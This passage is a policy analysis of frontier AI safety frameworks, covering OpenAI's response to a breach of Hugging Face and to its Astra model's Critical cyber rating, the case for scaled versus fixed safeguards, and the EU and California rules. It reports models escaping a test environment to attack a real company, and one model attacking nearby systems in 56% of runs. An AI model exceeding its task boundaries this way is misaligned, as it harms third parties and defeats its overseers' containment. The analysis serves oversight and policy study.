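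OpenAI first stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and checked each type of work before letting it resume. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and removed researchers' access to it. Over the following weeks, it required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent high-level access.

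OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It had focused on models in use inside the company and on the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered all training with tools. It then adopted the broader rule described earlier for models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the research, safety and security teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

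### Astra

On 7 August, about two and a half weeks after announcing its part in the breach, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases the finding on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

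The table shows what changed at each step.

| Step | Monitoring | Security | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Two-stage monitoring of customers, with strikes against accounts and expert review | Controls that earlier models already needed because OpenAI treated them as High for biology | Login for the strongest cyber abilities, and identity checks for frequent high-risk users |
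| July and August: response to the breach | All reinforcement learning and all tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | A temporary halt to the riskiest runs, then stronger isolation and fewer standing privileges | No further research use of the prototype |
| 7 August: Critical not ruled out | All use of Astra with tools | Encryption of Astra's weights, the strictest isolation, and a halt to work that fell short | Testing by selected outside bodies, and alignment tests before internal use |
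| 1–3 September: Critical | Monitoring of customers' sessions with tools, with the power to stop a task | The August controls, still in force | Advanced cyber work for a small group of testers at first, and more refusals for higher-risk accounts |

OpenAI introduced most of its internal measures for Astra at the first finding, when it only suspected that the model was Critical. The confirmation in September coincided mainly with the rules for customers, which OpenAI would have had to settle before the release anyway. As with Opus 4, the safeguards depended most on whether the developer could still rule out the danger.

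### Incident or measurement

OpenAI's different rules for Sol and Astra help separate the effects of the breach from those of the tests. Sol was classified as High both before and after the breach, so a new classification can't explain the new rules for models at its level. Those rules probably came mainly from the breach. The rules that applied only to Astra probably came from its test results.

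This comparison suggests that the breach led OpenAI to monitor all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, and that the finding about Astra led it to monitor the remaining uses of that model with tools. The breach also led to stronger isolation for frontier research in general, while Astra required the strictest level. The two effects are harder to separate for isolation, because OpenAI also applied the strictest level to all other cyber-related work, regardless of the model.

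The cause of the two-week pause in training is harder to identify. On 18 August, OpenAI cited both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for tightening its safeguards. In September, it said it had paused training after the breach to strengthen its training systems. But the company also told journalists that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, because its framework required this. The breach and the evidence about Astra probably both contributed to the pause, and the framework would have required some delay to Astra even without the breach.

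The two causes may also have reinforced each other. OpenAI was still rebuilding its research systems when it got the results for Astra, so it could apply stricter rules to work it had already interrupted. Without a recent serious incident, a company might have reacted more slowly to the same results.

The breach also provided evidence of what the models could do. SecureBio ranks real attacks and near misses as the strongest tier of evidence, and OpenAI said the incident implied that abilities seen in simulated attacks also applied in the real world. OpenAI learned that its models could break into a real company, but also that its test environment could not contain them and that its monitoring had gaps. Most of the changes after the breach addressed the weaknesses in containment and monitoring, which OpenAI would have needed to fix even if it had known exactly how capable Sol was.

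### What a finer estimate of Astra could have changed

OpenAI could tell that Astra was much more capable than Sol, but it had no good measure of how far Astra was over the Critical threshold. It had retired two of its tests for the High level because models had reached the top of the scale, and Astra got full marks on the public exploit test even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Critical is also the highest cyber level, so a higher estimate could not have triggered another one.

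The training halt depended more on whether the safeguards were ready than on how dangerous Astra appeared to be. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical. Between early August and that announcement, OpenAI loosened its restrictions on training even though the evidence that Astra was dangerous had grown stronger.

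For the release, OpenAI relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour. One test, based on the breach, gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving them. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model will behave reliably everywhere. These results concern what Astra is inclined to do, and a model's inclinations can become safer while it becomes more capable.

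A finer estimate would have been most useful for judging whether the protection against misuse had improved enough. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8, or about 1.6 units of strength in the earlier formula. If Astra could do five times as much harm as Sol, the amount of harm getting past its refusals would have stayed about the same. If it could do 50 times as much, that amount would have grown about tenfold, and OpenAI would have had to offset the increase with classifiers, monitoring or limits on access.

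## Whether scaled safeguards can be enforced

To check whether a developer has complied with a binary trigger, an outsider needs to know only whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the promised safeguards are in place. With scaled safeguards, the developer judges how far the model exceeds the threshold and how much more protection that justifies, so an outsider who thinks it judged badly can rarely say that it broke a promise.

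Lawyers face a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but a camera can enforce it. A court has to hear evidence about each case to enforce the duty of care.

Scaled safeguards are hard to enforce mainly because nobody can yet measure well enough how far a model exceeds the threshold. A scaled requirement can still be a rule. Income tax rises with income, and governments can enforce it because they publish the rates and can usually measure what people earn. If developers could measure the excess reliably and published a schedule of safeguards in advance, outsiders could check scaled safeguards almost as easily as safeguards that are the same for every model above the threshold.

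### Disputes over fixed lines

OpenAI's framework has fixed levels, but people have still disagreed about what it requires. In February 2026, after OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, safety experts said the company had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

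The framework's wording was unclear on this point. When the 2025 version was new, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy.

The breach of Hugging Face in July led to a bigger dispute. Three policy experts told Nolan that the models involved seemed to have met OpenAI's definition of Critical, or that OpenAI had to explain why they hadn't. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical label, and whether it would have suitable safeguards before going further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach didn't reach the Critical threshold,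 OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High and did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

Johnson acknowledged that OpenAI might have a defence. One way to meet the definition is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the breach may not have been severe enough. For example, the definition might require a flaw that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

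However, the fixed wording gave critics something to argue from. In February, OpenAI said that the misalignment safeguards did not apply because the model lacked long-range autonomy. In July, Johnson could reply that the models in the breach clearly had that autonomy, and ask where the safeguards were. If OpenAI had promised only safeguards in proportion to the risk, it could have called its protection proportionate both times, and Johnson would have had much less basis for arguing that it had broken its promise.

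A framework can be as vague about the safeguards it requires as about the threshold that triggers them. At the High level, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to the critique, the framework doesn't say how sure the company must be that they do. It also doesn't say whether a model reaches the High threshold for biology by enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or only by enabling all of them. A fixed threshold worded this loosely leaves the developer almost as much discretion as safeguards that scale with how far a model exceeds it.

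### Firm promises that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic described its 2025 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". The 2026 rewrite dropped this language.

GovAI's reviewers worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but the reviewers don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic publishes a report that admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new reports. They say Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

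The old promise was less firm than many people believed. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. The second version broadened this exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because the thresholds were ambiguous and the higher levels were difficult for one company to meet alone. It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so it could not count on regulation to make other companies follow. Anthropic could have defined the higher-level safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

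Competition was central to this argument. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, since admitting it could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Partly for this reason, GovAI's reviewers came to see the rewrite more positively than they had at first. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

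Anthropic kept some conditional promises to delay. They concern models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will at least match their protection, and delay until it can.

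These promises have definite consequences, but Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold, and it expects it often won't have enough information to tell. An outsider would find it very hard to prove that the company had "clear evidence" and ignored it.

### Where the pressure falls

Under a binary trigger, a developer pays for all of the safeguards or none, depending on one judgment about whether the model exceeds the threshold. Under the earlier formula, a model that could do $1 billion of harm needs safeguards costing $46 million, which reduce the remaining harm to $10 million. If its developer wrongly finds it below the threshold and adds no safeguards, the developer saves $46 million and the public faces the full $1 billion of harm. If a developer using scaled safeguards understates the harm by half, it saves only $7 million, and the remaining harm rises to $20 million.

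Developers are much more tempted to understate a model's danger when every model over the threshold needs the same safeguards, but mostly if the model is close enough to the threshold that a wrong result would be believable. If the threshold is 100, few people would believe that a model at 180 is below it. With scaled safeguards, a developer gains a little by understating the danger of any model over the threshold. It can also choose safeguards that are slightly too weak for its own estimate.

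With a fixed threshold, a company has to say whether its model crosses it, and a definite action should follow, so outsiders will usually notice a questionable verdict. They may still be unable to prove it wrong. For example, if test scores can be off by 15 points in either direction, a developer's score of 98 and an independent evaluator's score of 104 could easily differ by chance.

A small understatement is even harder to prove for one model, but an evaluator may detect it across many. Suppose a developer understates every model by 10 points, and an evaluator measures the same models with an equally accurate test. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 21 points (15 × √2) for one model but an average gap of only about 7 points (21 / √10) across ten, so the evaluator would probably detect the bias. This requires access to all ten models and checks only the estimates, so the evaluator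 would still have to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough.

Safeguards can also weaken gradually. If a company reduces their strength by 5% at each of ten reviews, only about 60% of the original strength remains, even though no single cut looked important. A change to a written rule is easier to see. For example, Anthropic's change log records that in 2024 the company began to allow six months of improvements after training, instead of three, before the next full assessment.

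A single breach is therefore easier to detect with a fixed threshold. Finding a persistent bias in scaled safeguards takes repeated independent testing, but each undetected understatement of a model's danger is likely to do less damage than wrongly concluding that a model needs no safeguards.

### What the law asks

European law comes closest to requiring scaled safeguards. Companies can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, says that developers should assess and reduce each risk in proportion to its size.

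A company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers based mainly on what its models can do. At least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached. This would prevent a developer from running out of levels, as OpenAI did in cybersecurity when Astra reached Critical. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

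The company may then proceed only if it decides the risk is acceptable. It must include a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its ability, and people may get around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model and strengthening its safeguards, and then assess the risk again. The Code also lets companies increase security in stages as capability rises.

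None of this directly requires a company to measure how far a model exceeds the threshold. The company must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it can express the result as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", so two models with very different capabilities could get the same word.

The reporting rules normally require a company to send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report must include all the relevant test results, details of the safety margin, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full ability. The AI Office could use this to estimate for itself how far the model exceeds the danger threshold. The public may be unable to do the same, because the company can send the report privately.

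A regulator needs experts who can challenge such a report. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that it would have to hire much more technical talent.

California's law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). When a developer releases a new model, it must report whether the model reached any of those thresholds, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The developer can therefore report a model barely over a threshold in the same way as one far over it.

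The law also leaves the quality of the assessment to the developer. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage the risk of catastrophes, which the analysis describes as events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but only up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). That is far less than the $7 million the developer in the example saves by understating the harm by half, though a company might commit several violations, and bad publicity could cost it more than the fine. The penalty also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than that it broke an exact schedule.

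Companies can also separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover the California law and the EU Code. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond legal requirements. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, regulators may be unable to enforce it.

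New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework, according to Anthropic. A duty to publish one doesn't in itself require a developer to estimate how far a model exceeds a threshold.

### A fixed minimum with reasons for anything more

A policy could require a fixed minimum set of safeguards for every model over the threshold and let the developer judge what to add. The developer would publish its best estimate of how far the model exceeded the threshold, what it had added, and why. Outside reviewers would check whether the minimum was in place and whether the developer's reasons for adding safeguards, or not adding them, were convincing.

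The developer would have to describe the minimum in terms of results for outsiders to be able to check it. The critique of OpenAI's framework suggests that companies say which attackers they intend to stop, and report when competent testers have tried a particular attack and failed. Outsiders would learn more from this than from a list of security principles.

For the models at 102 and 180, the minimum might be classifiers that a team of experts couldn't reliably get past in a month, and weights secured against criminal hackers. For the stronger model, the developer might report that the model's score could be anywhere from 150 to 210, and that it had added identity checks but not security against states. A reviewer could ask whether these safeguards would be enough even if the true score were 150. If they wouldn't, the reviewer could conclude that they were too weak without a more precise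 estimate.

Anthropic's current policy already resembles this design. ASL-3 is the minimum, and in its Risk Reports the company must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk and acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models add most of the danger. If the argument for proceeding depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

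Outside review is the weakest part of enforcement. The policy automatically requires it only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, without judging whether its safeguards were good enough.

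A company can also abandon outside review if nobody makes it continue. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI ignored this promise. The 2025 version calls for outside evaluation or review only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

Some commitments would be easy to check without measuring how far a model exceeds a threshold. GovAI's reviewers suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require board approval for models above a certain capability level. Governments could also set requirements that increase with the danger. Anthropic says it plans to propose a "regulatory ladder" of this kind.

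If the minimum safeguards were affordable, developers would have less reason to dispute whether a model had crossed the threshold. But the most expensive safeguards, such as protection against states, would then be above the minimum. For those, outsiders have to rely on the developer's reasons and on reviewers who can publish objections but can't stop a release.
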